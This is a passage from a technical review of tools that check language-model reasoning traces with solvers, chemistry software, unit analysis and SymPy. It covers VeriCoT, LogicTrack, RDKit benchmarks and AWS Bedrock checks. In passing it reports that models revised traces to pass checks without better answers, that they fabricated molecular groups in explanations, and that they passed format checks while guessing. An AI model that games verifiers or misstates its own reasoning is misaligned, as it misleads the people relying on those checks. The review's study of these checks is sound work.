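The same figures imply that on ProofWriter, 94% of the traces that passed had a correct answer, compared with only 61% of those that failed. On BioASQ the difference is much smaller, at 84% against 80%. About 86 of the 340 biomedical traces passed, and they contain only two or three more correct answers than 86 traces picked at random would. The difference for tax law falls between the two, at 87% against 79%, but only about 56 traces passed. All these figures measure whether the final answers are correct, and VeriCoT's flag precision and error recall can't be computed without labels for the individual steps.

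The last column shows the results when the researchers turned off the generation of premises. Roughly nine in ten of the passes disappeared, and on tax law almost all of them did. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because this version checks a step for consistency only if the step reports a fact from the document or from common sense, but that should make passing easier. So in nearly every passing trace, Z3 proves only that the steps follow from premises that a language model supplied.

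In an optional stage of VeriCoT, a separate language model call judges each premise. The model judged between 87% and 96% of the premises taken from a source text to be faithful to that text. It accepted from 84% of common-sense premises on tax law to 93% on BioASQ. These rates compound over a trace, as coverage does. If a tax-law trace needs four common-sense premises, each with an independent 84% chance of being acceptable, all four are acceptable only about half the time.

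A generated premise can also assume what it should support. In Charlie's first step, the premise and the step are identical, so Z3's proof is trivial and the only real check is whether the question supports the premise. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), which uses a solver to reward models for good steps, guards against a related problem. A step can be entailed because it is true in every possible situation or repeats an earlier step, so the method tests separately whether a valid step adds anything new.

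Feng and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They argue that someone checking a trace by hand has to notice missing assumptions, which is hard, whereas VeriCoT lists the assumptions and the reader has to decide whether to accept them. An assumption like "The sky is purple" is then easy to reject. That seems right for a tax adviser with one important case and an hour to check it, but VeriCoT helps much less when nobody reads the list.

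The list of premises can also be incomplete. One step in a ProofWriter trace was that a mouse eats a tiger and "no other eating relationships exist". VeriCoT labelled the step ungrounded. The step is actually false, because the supplied text also states that the rabbit eats the dog. The model had not included that sentence in its premises, so the solver could not find the conflict.

Models can use the labels to revise their traces. After one round of revision, the pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy changed little, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA. Most of the revisions seem to have made the traces easier to verify without improving the answers.

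### Checking each step before the next one

VeriCoT waits for the whole trace. By then an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it, and a user may already have acted on the answer. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, run the solver while the model is still writing. The model has to set out each step in three parts: the facts it uses, any linguistic bridge it relies on (such as "a father is a parent"), and the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the parts into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the facts and the bridge entail the conclusion. Each step then gets a score:

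score = λ · fidelity + (1 − λ) · verification

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the facts come from the problem, the bridge is acceptable and the formulas do not conflict, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 for a proved step, 0 for a refuted or untranslatable one, and a value in between if Z3 cannot decide. If the step scores at least 0.8 and the average so far is at least 0.5, the model continues. Otherwise, it gets a short explanation of what went wrong and rewrites the step. The system keeps the solver's results and the judge's assessments in an audit log that a reader can check step by step.

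A step can be regenerated at most twice. If both attempts fail, the best-scoring candidate goes into the trace anyway so that the model can continue. A finished trace can therefore contain steps that never passed.

Hu, Yang and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of questions, including ProofWriter, SARA, school science and everyday inferences about described scenes. The table gives averages over the eight sets for four of the models, in percent, without and with LogicTrack.

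| Model | Steps not verified | Correct answers | Correct answer and every step verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.3 → 19.0 | 70.7 → 78.5 | 21.5 → 46.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.3 → 25.7 | 68.5 → 70.4 | 26.1 → 39.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 → 18.7 | 55.1 → 56.8 | 9.2 → 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 62.7 → 54.8 | 81.0 → 81.1 | 19.4 → 27.3 |

Verification improved far more than accuracy. With Llama, the share of correct answers with a fully verified trace more than tripled, while accuracy rose by less than two points. Gemini had the most correct answers of the four models and also the most unverified steps, so how well a model's prose suits the checker has little to do with how often the model is right. On tax law, LogicTrack raised the unverified share of Gemini's traces from 55.0% to 68.4%.

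The verified shares may be a little too high. GPT-4o-mini both translates the steps and judges whether the translations are faithful, and as a judge it is told to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts. It is also one of the seven models under test, and the one whose accuracy improved most. Each retry after a failed step also gives a bad step another chance to pass because of a mistranslation.

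An experiment on SARA tested the two parts of the score separately. Fidelity, a model's judgement of whether the premises were legitimate, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.7 points on its own, and the solver alone raised it by 12.9. For Llama, the gains were 11.0 points from fidelity and 9.6 from the solver. Judging the premises therefore helped accuracy about as much as the proofs did. Only the solver made a large difference to the share of verified steps, as expected, since it defines that share.

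SymStep avoids the translation problem by restricting what the model can write. Usmanova and colleagues have the model solve puzzles one assertion at a time, each giving a person, an attribute and a value in a fixed format. A program keeps a grid of the values still possible for each person. When the model asserts that Bob's house is blue, the program crosses blue off for everyone else. If that leaves someone with only one possible colour, the program fills it in. About 60% of the assignments come from this bookkeeping rather than from the model.

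The program checks every assertion, but only for consistency. An optional version, SymStep+G, also gives the model a hint about which open cell has the fewest possibilities left. On 35 ZebraLogicBench puzzles, Claude Haiku solved 80% with the consistency check alone and 97% with the hint added. Haiku solved all 15 problems from the analytical reasoning part of the US law school admission test with either version, but it also solved them all when it answered directly.

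The researchers then tested each component separately on six puzzles, running each puzzle three times. With hints alone, Haiku solved all of them. With the consistency check alone, it solved 72%, and the check found no contradictions. Haiku failed because it got stuck, so the gain in this experiment came from hints about where to look next. Outside puzzles, the fixed format can lower accuracy. On 35 algebra word problems, SymStep without hints solved 66%, compared with 89% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

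### What first-order logic expresses badly

VeriCoT and LogicTrack both translate steps into first-order logic, which has objects, properties, relations, "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Better translation will reduce their mistakes, but it won't help with the many sentences in legal and medical writing that have no good equivalent in first-order logic.

Rules with exceptions are a familiar difficulty in translating text into logic. One guideline might state that patients with strep throat should get penicillin, and another that patients with a penicillin allergy should not. A doctor reads the second as an exception to the first. If a translator writes both as rules for all patients, the formulas contradict each other for a patient with strep throat and the allergy, and any conclusion then follows. Adding "and has no penicillin allergy" to the first rule removes the contradiction,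 but the solver then cannot apply that rule to a patient whose record does not mention allergies unless somebody adds the premise that there are none.

Adding that premise is a *default*, which means assuming the normal case and withdrawing the conclusion if contrary evidence turns up. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. Lawyers use defaults constantly. In one of Feng and colleagues' tax examples, Alice pays Bob $3,200 for farm work, and the question is whether section 3306(c)(1) applies. Under the translated rule, the section covers everyone who does agricultural labor, but the provision in the US tax code has an "unless" clause for employers with a large farm payroll or many workers. The facts mention only Bob, so a lawyer would assume that Alice employs nobody else, but first-order logic provides no basis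 for that assumption.

In the same trace, the model remarked that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT labelled the sentence untranslatable because it expresses a possibility, not a fact. After the model received the label, it deleted the sentence, and the revised trace passed. The remark was not needed for the answer, but a client would want a real legal opinion to mention a doubt about jurisdiction.

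Words of degree such as "most" cause a different problem, because the translation into logic often succeeds but changes the meaning. If most patients respond to a drug and most who respond go home within a week, it does not follow that most patients go home within a week. If "most" means 60% both times, the two statements guarantee only that 36% of patients do. But a translator that turns "most" into "all" gives Z3 an argument it can prove. Z3 can handle the percentages if the trace states them.

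In a biomedical example from Feng and colleagues, one premise is that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons. The model added a common-sense premise that any large therapeutic polymer weighs more than that. A later step, which said the channels are permeable to such drugs, therefore contradicted the premises. Feng and colleagues count this as catching a subtle error, and it may be, but the source text also reports evidence that large therapeutic molecules can travel by a closely related route. If "up to 1,000" describes a typical range, the contradiction comes from translating it into logic as a strict limit.

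Causal claims are also hard to express in logic. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer becomes false if it is written as "everyone who smokes gets lung cancer", which also implies that anyone without lung cancer does not smoke. One can instead declare a relation called "causes" and state that it holds between smoking and lung cancer, but nothing follows from that statement until someone writes rules for how causes behave.

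Logicians have developed other systems for most of this, including default logics, probabilistic logics and modal logics for possibility, and some have working solvers. So these are limits of one formal language, not of symbolic checking in general. But a translator using these systems would have to judge from the meaning of each sentence what kind of statement it makes. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) takes a more modest approach, breaking an answer into single claims, sending the logical ones to a solver for proof, and having a group of language models vote on those that rest on common sense.

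### A commercial version and its stated limits

AWS sells a solver-based check as part of Bedrock, its platform for building AI applications. The check tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules and does not need the reasoning trace. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models first turn a document such as a staff handbook into formal rules and variables, which the customer can review and correct. When a user asks a question, several models independently translate the question and answer into formal logic, and the share of models that agree serves as a confidence score. An SMT solver then compares the translation with the rules.

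This arrangement addresses VeriCoT's main weakness because people can inspect the rules before anyone relies on them, and no model has to invent a premise to make an answer pass. It works for parental leave because a company has a limited number of rules about it, but nobody could write down in advance all the premises that a medical trace might use.

The four main results match the relations given earlier. An answer is VALID if the rules and the stated facts entail it, INVALID if they contradict it, and SATISFIABLE if it could be true or false depending on something unstated. The result is IMPOSSIBLE if the facts or the rules conflict among themselves. Three further results cover conflicting translations, input that is too complex, and text with no translation.

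One of AWS's examples is the rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. If a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they are eligible and the chatbot replies "yes", the result is VALID. If the employee has worked there for six months and the chatbot still replies "yes", the result is SATISFIABLE as long as the policy has no other rule, because this rule doesn't exclude anyone. Most people would call that answer wrong, but to get INVALID, somebody has to add that *only* employees who meet the rule's conditions are eligible, which the handbook's author probably took for granted.

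A VALID result from AWS's Automated Reasoning checks covers only what the policy's variables can express. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The service may find the claim valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. AWS also warns that documents with nested conditions or contradictory statements may not translate cleanly into formal logic, and that exponents and irrational numbers can make the solver time out. The service supports only US English, and it reports its findings without blocking an answer.

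AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". Customers can trade coverage for accuracy by raising the confidence threshold, which makes the definite results more reliable but returns more answers as ambiguous. AWS recommends in its documentation that customers treat any untranslated text as a warning, because the solver has not checked it.

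## The case for checking only what a domain tool can decide: molecules and chemistry toolkits

VeriCoT and the AWS service both start by translating English into logic, but have to leave some text untranslated. Other researchers skip this translation and pick out the claims that an established tool can settle. They run the tool on those claims and report everything else as unchecked. In chemistry the tool is usually RDKit.

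One argument for this approach is that a chemist writes the formal test for a property such as "contains a carboxylic acid" only once. Other chemists can inspect the test, and it then applies unchanged to every trace. VeriCoT, by contrast, requires a language model to translate each new sentence and supply missing premises. Li and colleagues add that a claim about a molecule's structure is true or false of a particular arrangement of atoms, which software can inspect, whereas most reasoning in ordinary language has no such object to check it against.

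Supporters accept low coverage as a tradeoff. If a tool confirms four claims, refutes one and leaves the other ten sentences unchecked, the report is still useful as long as it doesn't present those ten as verified.

### How RDKit reads a molecule

RDKit stores a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The usual input is SMILES, which writes the graph as a line of text. Parentheses mark branches, a repeated digit joins two atoms to close a ring, and lowercase letters mark aromatic atoms, which belong to rings like benzene whose atoms share some of their electrons. SMILES normally omits hydrogens, and RDKit calculates how many to add to each atom from the number of bonds that atom can form. Ethanol, `CCO`, has three atoms in the graph and nine once RDKit adds the hydrogens.

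RDKit checks a SMILES string for some chemical errors as it reads it. Its introductory guide shows it rejecting `CO(C)C` because the oxygen would have three bonds, and `c1cc1` because three aromatic carbons cannot take alternating single and double bonds. A string that passes describes a graph that obeys these rules, but the compound may still be impossible to make.

Much of the rest is counting and searching. RDKit adds up the atoms to get the formula and searches the graph for rings. It decides whether two strings describe the same molecule by rewriting both in a standard form. For example, `C1=CC=CN=C1` and `n1ccccc1` both become `c1ccncc1`, which is pyridine. It finds a molecule's *Murcko scaffold* by keeping the rings and the chains that link them and removing the side chains, so the scaffold of toluene (a benzene ring with a methyl group) is benzene.

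To identify functional groups, chemists write patterns in SMARTS, an extension of SMILES that can set conditions on atoms and bonds. For example, the pattern `[OX2H]` matches an oxygen with two connections, one of them to a hydrogen. RDKit then looks for atoms in the molecule's graph that meet every condition, so whoever wrote the pattern decides what counts as that functional group.

### A small molecule and its conventions

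2-Pyridone (`O=c1cccc[nH]1`) has a ring of five carbons and a nitrogen. The nitrogen carries a hydrogen, and a carbon next to the nitrogen is double-bonded to an oxygen outside the ring. Suppose a trace makes six claims about the molecule.

| Claim | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Its formula is C5H5NO | Count the atoms | Pass |
| It has one ring | Search for rings | Pass |
| The ring is aromatic | RDKit's default rules | Pass |
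| | MDL rules | Fail |
| It contains an amide | `[#6](=O)[#7]` | Pass |
| | `C(=O)N` | Fail |
| It has a hydroxyl group | `[OX2H]` | Fail |
| It is easy to make | None | Unchecked |

RDKit's developers write that chemists cannot agree on a definition of aromaticity and that one has to "pick something arbitrary and stick to it". RDKit's default rules call a ring aromatic if its atoms contribute 4N + 2 shared electrons, where N is a whole number. In 2-pyridone, four carbons contribute one electron each, the nitrogen contributes two, and the carbon bonded to oxygen contributes none. That makes six, so the ring passes with N = 1. RDKit also supports the MDL rules, which exclude any atom that contributes two electrons or has a double bond pointing out of the ring, and so do not classify 2-pyridone as aromatic.

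Whether the amide claim passes depends on the SMARTS pattern used to check it. An amide has a carbon with a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen. The obvious pattern, `C(=O)N`, doesn't match here because a capital C or N in SMARTS matches only non-aromatic atoms, and RDKit has just labelled this ring aromatic. Writing the atoms by atomic number, as `[#6]` and `[#7]`, removes that restriction. The cheminformatics blog Blopig describes pyridone as an aromatic ring with a lactam, which is a cyclic amide, so a chemist would probably accept the amide claim even though `C(=O)N` doesn't match.

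The hydroxyl claim is false for this graph. However, the hydrogen on the nitrogen can move to the oxygen, which gives 2-hydroxypyridine, and in solution the two forms turn into each other. RDKit checks whichever form the string describes. If the oxygen is one place further round the ring, as in 3-pyridone, the corresponding string is invalid because the four remaining carbons have to pair up in double bonds, and the one between the nitrogen and the carbon bonded to oxygen has no partner. According to Blopig, chemists draw this compound in other forms.

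Even the number of rings in a molecule can depend on a definition. Cubane has eight carbons at the corners of a cube, and most people would count each of the six faces as a ring. The smallest set of rings from which one can build all the others has only five (12 bonds − 8 atoms + 1). RDKit has a function for each count. A useful fail verdict therefore names the rule or pattern behind it, so that a reader can tell an error from a difference in convention.

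### What a molecular graph can settle

*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 features that software can compute from a molecule's graph. They include the formula, ring counts, branch points, the longest carbon chain, stereocentres (atoms that can have mirror-image arrangements), hydrogen-bond donors, functional groups and the Murcko scaffold. The researchers used these features to write 5,111 questions about 849 molecules.

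The best of 38 open-weight models answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, though these tasks are trivial for RDKit. These were 2025 models, and newer ones should do better. The models also did worse when the researchers wrote the same molecule as a different SMILES string, which makes no difference to RDKit once it has built the graph. For claims of this kind, RDKit has been far more reliable than the models it checks.

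A model can be asked how many times a feature appears in a molecule, or which atoms make up each instance. The model might correctly guess that a molecule has three rings, but guessing the atoms in each ring is much harder. Asking for the atoms therefore makes the check stricter without requiring a better tool.

Bartmann and colleagues also ran their programs on 10,000 random molecules and found no internal inconsistencies. This shows that the programs apply their conventions consistently, but a chemist might not choose those conventions, such as treating the two forms of 2-pyridone as different molecules. The benchmark leaves out solubility, biological activity and most reaction outcomes, for which no exact program exists. Its one reaction task covers only single-step changes to one molecule where a fixed rule gives one product.

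### Fabricated groups in chemistry traces

Li and colleagues used checks like these to measure how often models make up parts of molecules. They count a claim in the trace that a functional group is present as fabricated if the group appears nowhere in the evidence for the task. When a model produces a molecule from a description, the evidence is the description, the model's answer and the reference answer. When a model describes a molecule, the evidence is only that molecule. In *retrosynthesis*, where a model works backwards from a product to its starting materials, the evidence is the product and the proposed starting materials.

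This definition is lenient. If a model proposes the wrong molecule and describes it accurately, none of its claims count as fabricated.

The researchers tested four models from different families: Chem-R, ChemDFM-R, ether-0 and a small version of the general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The twelve tasks covered describing molecules, producing molecules from descriptions, retrosynthesis, and designing, editing and optimizing molecules. Even the best model fabricated about 14% of the claims that the software could check. In one trace, Chem-R wrote about nitrogen atoms and then gave the correct molecule, which contains no nitrogen.

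On the 3,300 problems that required generating a molecule from a description, 35% of Chem-R's traces contained a fabrication. The bottom row of this table is derived from the totals that Li and colleagues report.

| Chem-R's answer | No fabrication found | At least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% |

The earlier figure, that about 31% of the correct answers came with a fabrication, is based on the 13% in the table's top row. The check would be almost no help to someone choosing between answers, because the answer was wrong in 63% of the traces with a fabrication and in 57% of those without one. This fits the researchers' finding that changing a group's name in the trace rarely changes Chem-R's answer. The check is more useful to a chemist who plans to rely on the explanation.

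The check's flag precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, is uncertain because a chemist's audit of the extracted claims included claims that passed. Extraction mistakes are more likely to cause a fail than a pass, because a group the software misreads is usually missing from the molecule. Groups that a trace mentions only as part of a precursor could also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues filter these out when the task is to produce a molecule from a description, but not in the other tasks.

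### Checking a sequence of steps

A list of functional groups is only a small part of a chemical argument. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, check more of it with ChemCoTBench-V2, a benchmark of 5,620 problems in 18 tasks that involve understanding, editing and optimizing molecules, and predicting reactions. Each step has a short explanation and a structured field, such as a ring count or a SMILES string. A program checks only the field. The model has to follow this format instead of writing freely, but the format removes most of the difficulty of extracting checkable claims from prose.

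The benchmark scores a response in three layers: whether the final answer is right, whether the trace follows the template, and whether the contents of the fields are correct. The last layer uses *intrinsic checks*, which need no stored solution, and *reference checks*, which compare the fields with those in a stored trace. For example, intrinsic checks test whether a SMILES string is valid, whether the stated ring count matches RDKit's, or whether a reaction step conserves atoms and charge.

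The table gives averages for eight models, tested in May 2026. A trace counts only if every relevant field passes.

| Task family | Template score | All intrinsic checks passed | All reference checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding molecules | At least 97% | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| Editing molecules | 97.0% | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| Predicting reactions | At least 97% | 38.6% | 22.6% |

Models had the most trouble with facts about the whole molecule. The most common failure was in the ring count, at 29.8% when they added a group and 27.6% when they removed one. In the optimization tasks, about 99% of the claimed changes to functional groups matched the new molecule, but 73% to 83% of the scaffold preservation checks failed. Some failures have more to do with notation than chemistry. In the ring-counting task, 67% of traces failed when the model had to write a SMARTS pattern for the ring, which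 a chemist working on paper would never need to do.

In one editing problem, Qwen3.5 Plus had to replace a fluorine atom with a pyrrolidine ring. It picked the right atom and ring, but in the SMILES string it reused the digit 1, which already marked an open ring elsewhere in the molecule. The string was still valid but described a molecule with nine rings, while the trace gave seven. RDKit detected the mismatch without a reference answer.

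A model can also pass intrinsic checks when its answers are barely better than guesses. In one task, models rank three sets of reaction conditions by yield. The intrinsic checks require the model to compare every pair, avoid circular preferences and give a ranking that agrees with its comparisons. On average, 99.4% of traces passed, but the models put the best conditions first only about 35% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed every intrinsic check but ranked the conditions in reverse order, putting those with a measured yield of 37% first, 48% second and 68% last.

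Only 11.6% of the ranking traces matched the reference in every field. The measured yields show that many of the rankings were wrong, but a trace can also differ from the reference without being wrong. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the reference traces after seeing the correct answers, and the researchers kept those that passed the automatic checks. A trace can fail the comparison because it takes another valid route or labels the same reaction differently. In another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the product of a single reaction step correctly 55% of the time, yet no trace from any model matched the reference in every field, which suggests a problem with the comparison rather than the chemistry.

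Three expert chemists judged the steps in a sample of 300 traces. The program agreed with their majority verdict on 87.4% of steps, close to the 90.1% agreement among the chemists. Most disagreements came from optimization, condition ranking and retrosynthesis, where several routes can be valid. For this reason, Guo and colleagues describe a match with the reference as agreement with the benchmark, and they don't use reference traces for optimization.

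### Adding reference databases

RDKit can compute a formula from a structure, but it can't determine which structure a new drug's name refers to. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) adds databases for such facts. Its checker first looks for errors in the notation, then looks up the compound's identity in PubChem or the Materials Project, then consults tables of measured or computed properties. If a claim fails, the system gives the model the database value and asks it to answer again.

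In a test of four models on 528 prompts, 22% of the molecular formulas the models gave were wrong before checking. The error rate was 0% for the best-known compounds and 58% for the most recent, so a lookup helps most with recent compounds. Checking reduced the overall rate to 4%. Almost all of the improvement came from the two open-weight models, since GPT-5.5 had made hardly any errors and Claude Sonnet 5 improved only from 10% to 8%.

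These rates exclude answers in which the software found no formula for the compound. If those count as failures, 25% of answers failed even with checking. Asking the models to criticize their own work without a database hardly helped with formulas. For formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), this self-criticism corrected 35 answers and spoiled 55.

Polat and colleagues write the error rate after correction as

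e₁ = e₀(1 − rp) + (1 − e₀)fb

where e₀ is the original error rate, r is the error recall, p is the chance that the model corrects a flagged error, f is the chance that the checker flags a correct claim, and b is the chance that the model then spoils it. For formulas, e₀ = 0.22, r = 0.82 and p = 0.97. If the second term is negligible, the result is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045, close to the observed 4%.

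The models corrected between 80% and 97% of flagged errors across all types of claim. However, the share of errors that were flagged ranged from 19% to 94%, so finding the errors was the main limit. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong. The checker caught none of those errors while the model was working, and the error rate did not improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote formulas with subscript characters, as in C₉H₈O₄, which the extraction software could not read. Half of its formulas were wrong, and checking did not correct them.

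The researchers also compared the checker with a language model acting as a judge on saved traces. Recall was higher on these traces than during live correction because the claims were already written out.

| Type of claim | Checker: flag precision | Checker: error recall | Judge: flag precision | Judge: error recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 51% | 92% | 86% | 71% |
| Formation energy | 55% | 31% | 53% | 53% |
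| Space group | 20% | 69% | 67% | 38% |

About half of the checker's flags on formulas were false alarms, even though looking up a formula is exact. The most likely cause is the extraction step, which has to match each formula in the text to a compound. False alarms matter less here than they would in a report for a human reader, because the model receives the correct value with each flag. The judge had higher precision on formulas but did not supply the correct value.

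A database can also hold a different quantity from the one the model gave. A *band gap* is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. The checker flagged 116 band gaps as wrong, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database held computed values, which the researchers say are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. Once they accepted either kind of value, the error rate for band gaps fell from 34.6% to zero.

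Correct facts did not always lead to correct answers either. On 52 problems that used a formula or formation energy to work out something else, such as a molar mass, accuracy was 83% without checking and 80% with it, which is not a significant difference. An audit found that 203 of 205 flags concerned side remarks with no bearing on the answer, and nothing checked the arithmetic that determined the answer. Adding a step that recomputed the final quantity from the verified facts raised accuracy to 90%.

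### What no toolkit decides

Most of what chemists argue about cannot be read from a molecular graph or looked up in a table. Suppose a trace gives the *para* product, with the new group opposite the methyl group, as the main product of adding a nitro group to toluene. RDKit can confirm that this product is a valid molecule, that its formula is C7H7NO2 and that the atoms balance. The *ortho* product, where the two groups are neighbours, would pass the same checks. With the usual mixture of nitric and sulfuric acid, the *ortho* product is more common, so the trace is wrong even though it passes every check.

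Guo and colleagues' intrinsic checks require a predicted yield to be a number from 0 to 100 that matches the final answer, so 5% and 95% can both pass, whatever the true yield is. A program can reject a mechanism step that loses an atom or a charge, but a wrong mechanism can still conserve both. A molecule that matches a reaction rule doesn't show that a synthesis is feasible, because another part of the molecule might react first in the flask.

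Some programs do return a number for questions like these, but the number is an estimate. To score solubility, Guo and colleagues use

score = 0.16 + 0.066D − 0.074A − 0.0062M − 0.63L

where D and A are the numbers of hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors, M is the molecular weight, and L is an estimate of how strongly the molecule prefers an oily liquid to water. The formula gives the same result every time. A pass means that the score went up, and the real compound may still dissolve no better.

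Chemistry toolkits are even less able to check a model's reasons. If a model writes in its trace, "I put a fluorine here to stop the liver from breaking the drug down", RDKit can confirm that the fluorine is there. It can't check whether the fluorine would protect the drug, which requires an experiment, or whether that was why the model chose it, which requires studying the model.

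## Units, algebra and physical laws as partial checks

A chemist can give RDKit a molecule's graph, but a physics solution has no single object for software to inspect, so researchers check it in parts. Software can test whether the units in an equation agree, whether one line of algebra follows from another, and whether the results obey a law such as conservation of energy. These tests mostly don't check how the AI model set up the problem, including what it included in the system, what it left out and which approximations it used.

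Suppose a model is asked how fast a solid ball is moving after it rolls from rest down a ramp 2 m high, and it treats the ball as a block sliding without friction. It sets the potential energy lost, mgh, equal to the kinetic energy, ½mv², and gets v = √(2gh) = 6.3 m/s. The correct answer is 5.3 m/s, because some of the energy goes into spinning the ball. The model's solution would pass most of the checks in this section.

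### How a program checks units

Habera and Zilian (2026), in *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs*, distinguish a *dimension* (a kind of quantity, such as length) from a *unit* (a scale for measuring it, such as the metre). They write each dimension as a vector of seven exponents, one for each base dimension in the International System of Units (SI): length, mass, time, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. Most problems in mechanics need only the first three, so velocity (length divided by time) can be written as (1, 0, −1), acceleration as (1, 0, −2) and force as (1, 1, −2).

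Multiplying two quantities adds their vectors, and dividing subtracts them. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its vector by that power. Pure numbers have a vector of zeros, and so must anything inside a sine or an exponential. An equation passes if both sides have the same vector and every sum adds only quantities with matching vectors. Here is the calculation for the sliding-block formula and for a misremembered version of it.

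| | v = √(2gh) | v = √(2g/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Start with g | (1, 0, −2) | (1, 0, −2) |
| Multiply or divide by h | (2, 0, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Take the square root | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Compare with v | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The dimensional calculation is exact and takes almost no time, but it requires knowing what each symbol means. In physics, E can stand for energy, an electric field or the stiffness of a material. In *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026), a language model reads the problem and assigns the dimensions, and a reference list of 247 physical quantities supports the check.

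A checker can also work out a missing dimension from the equations. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), which describes a program that searches for formulas, explains that all such constraints are linear, so a program can solve them together exactly. This matters because equations can each pass alone and still conflict. If a trace gives the force of a spring as F = kx, then k has the vector (0, 1, −2). If it later gives air resistance as F = kv, then k has the vector (0, 1, −1), so no single k fits both equations. The model may have confused two constants, or it may have used one letter for two things, as people often do, in which case flagging the conflict is a false alarm.

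Unit conventions also cause false alarms. Particle theorists often choose units in which the speed of light is 1 and leave it out of their equations, so E = mc² becomes E = m. A checker set up for SI units would reject this equation even though it is correct.

Quantities with the same dimension can have different units. Habera and Zilian recount that NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because ground software produced results in pound-force seconds while the navigation system expected newton-seconds. Both are units of impulse and have the same dimension, so a checker must also track units to detect that the numbers differ by a factor of about 4.4.

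Some compilers check units before a program runs. In an example from *Decidable By Construction* (2026), the compiler accepts F − ma and rejects F − mv. The check catches a velocity used in place of an acceleration, but it doesn't show that the program has the right force or mass.

### Errors that units cannot reveal

*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) describes matching units as necessary but not sufficient for an equation to be physically plausible. A collision problem shows four ways a wrong equation can pass. A 3 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg cart coming the other way at 5 m/s, and they stick together. The collision conserves momentum, so afterwards the carts move at (3 × 3 − 1 × 5) / 4 = 1 m/s. Their kinetic energy is ½ × 4 × 1² = 2 J.

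| Error | Calculation in the trace | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing factor of ½ | 4 × 1² | 4 J |
| Wrong sign | Speed is (3 × 3 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 3.5 m/s | 24.5 J |
| Initial speed in place of final speed | ½ × 4 × 3² | 18 J |
| Wrong law (no kinetic energy lost) | ½ × 3 × 3² + ½ × 1 × 5² | 26 J |

All four results are energies, so a unit checker passes every line.

Different quantities can have the same dimensions. Torque, the turning effect of a force, and energy both have the vector (2, 1, −2). A motor that exerts a torque of 40 newton-metres through one full turn does 2π × 40 = 251 J of work, but a unit checker also passes a line that gives the work as 40 J.

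Dimensional analysis also doesn't determine which of several laws applies. For example, the drag on a sphere of diameter D moving at speed v through a fluid of density ρ and viscosity μ is proportional to μDv in slow flow and roughly proportional to ρv²D² in fast flow. Both expressions have the dimension of force. For a tennis ball at 40 m/s, the slow-flow formula gives about 0.0005 N and the fast-flow formula about 2 N. Which formula applies depends on the Reynolds number, ρvD/μ. Dimensional analysis can produce this number, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, it doesn't rank the possible dimensionless combinations by how much they matter.

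The ball on the ramp is a similar case. The correct formula is v = √(10gh/7), and it has the same vector as √(2gh).

### Checking algebra with SymPy

SymPy is a free Python library that manipulates formulas exactly. To test a line of algebra, a checker can subtract one side from the other and have SymPy simplify the difference. If the result is zero, the two sides are equal. Suppose a trace goes from mgh = ½mv² to v = √(gh). Putting this v back into the first equation leaves a difference of ½mgh, so the step fails, though a unit checker would have missed the error.

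A non-zero result is less conclusive, because no program can recognize every expression that equals zero, and SymPy sometimes fails to simplify a difference that is zero. The checker can then substitute random numbers for the symbols, and a clearly non-zero value shows that the step is wrong. The checker also needs the assumptions behind the trace. For example, SymPy leaves √(v²) unchanged unless someone has declared v positive.

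Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, used SymPy to choose among solutions to problems from TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each problem. The researchers turned each final formula into a Python function and ran it on five inputs to keep one solution for each distinct answer. An agent built on the same model then went through each remaining solution step by step. It wrote and ran a SymPy script for each calculation, compared the result with the solution, and then marked the whole solution as right or wrong. The agent repeated this process several times for each solution. The researchers chose the solution with the best average mark and used a separate round of comparisons to break ties.

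| Method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model judges each solution without SymPy | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| SymPy agent | 71.4% | 54.5% |
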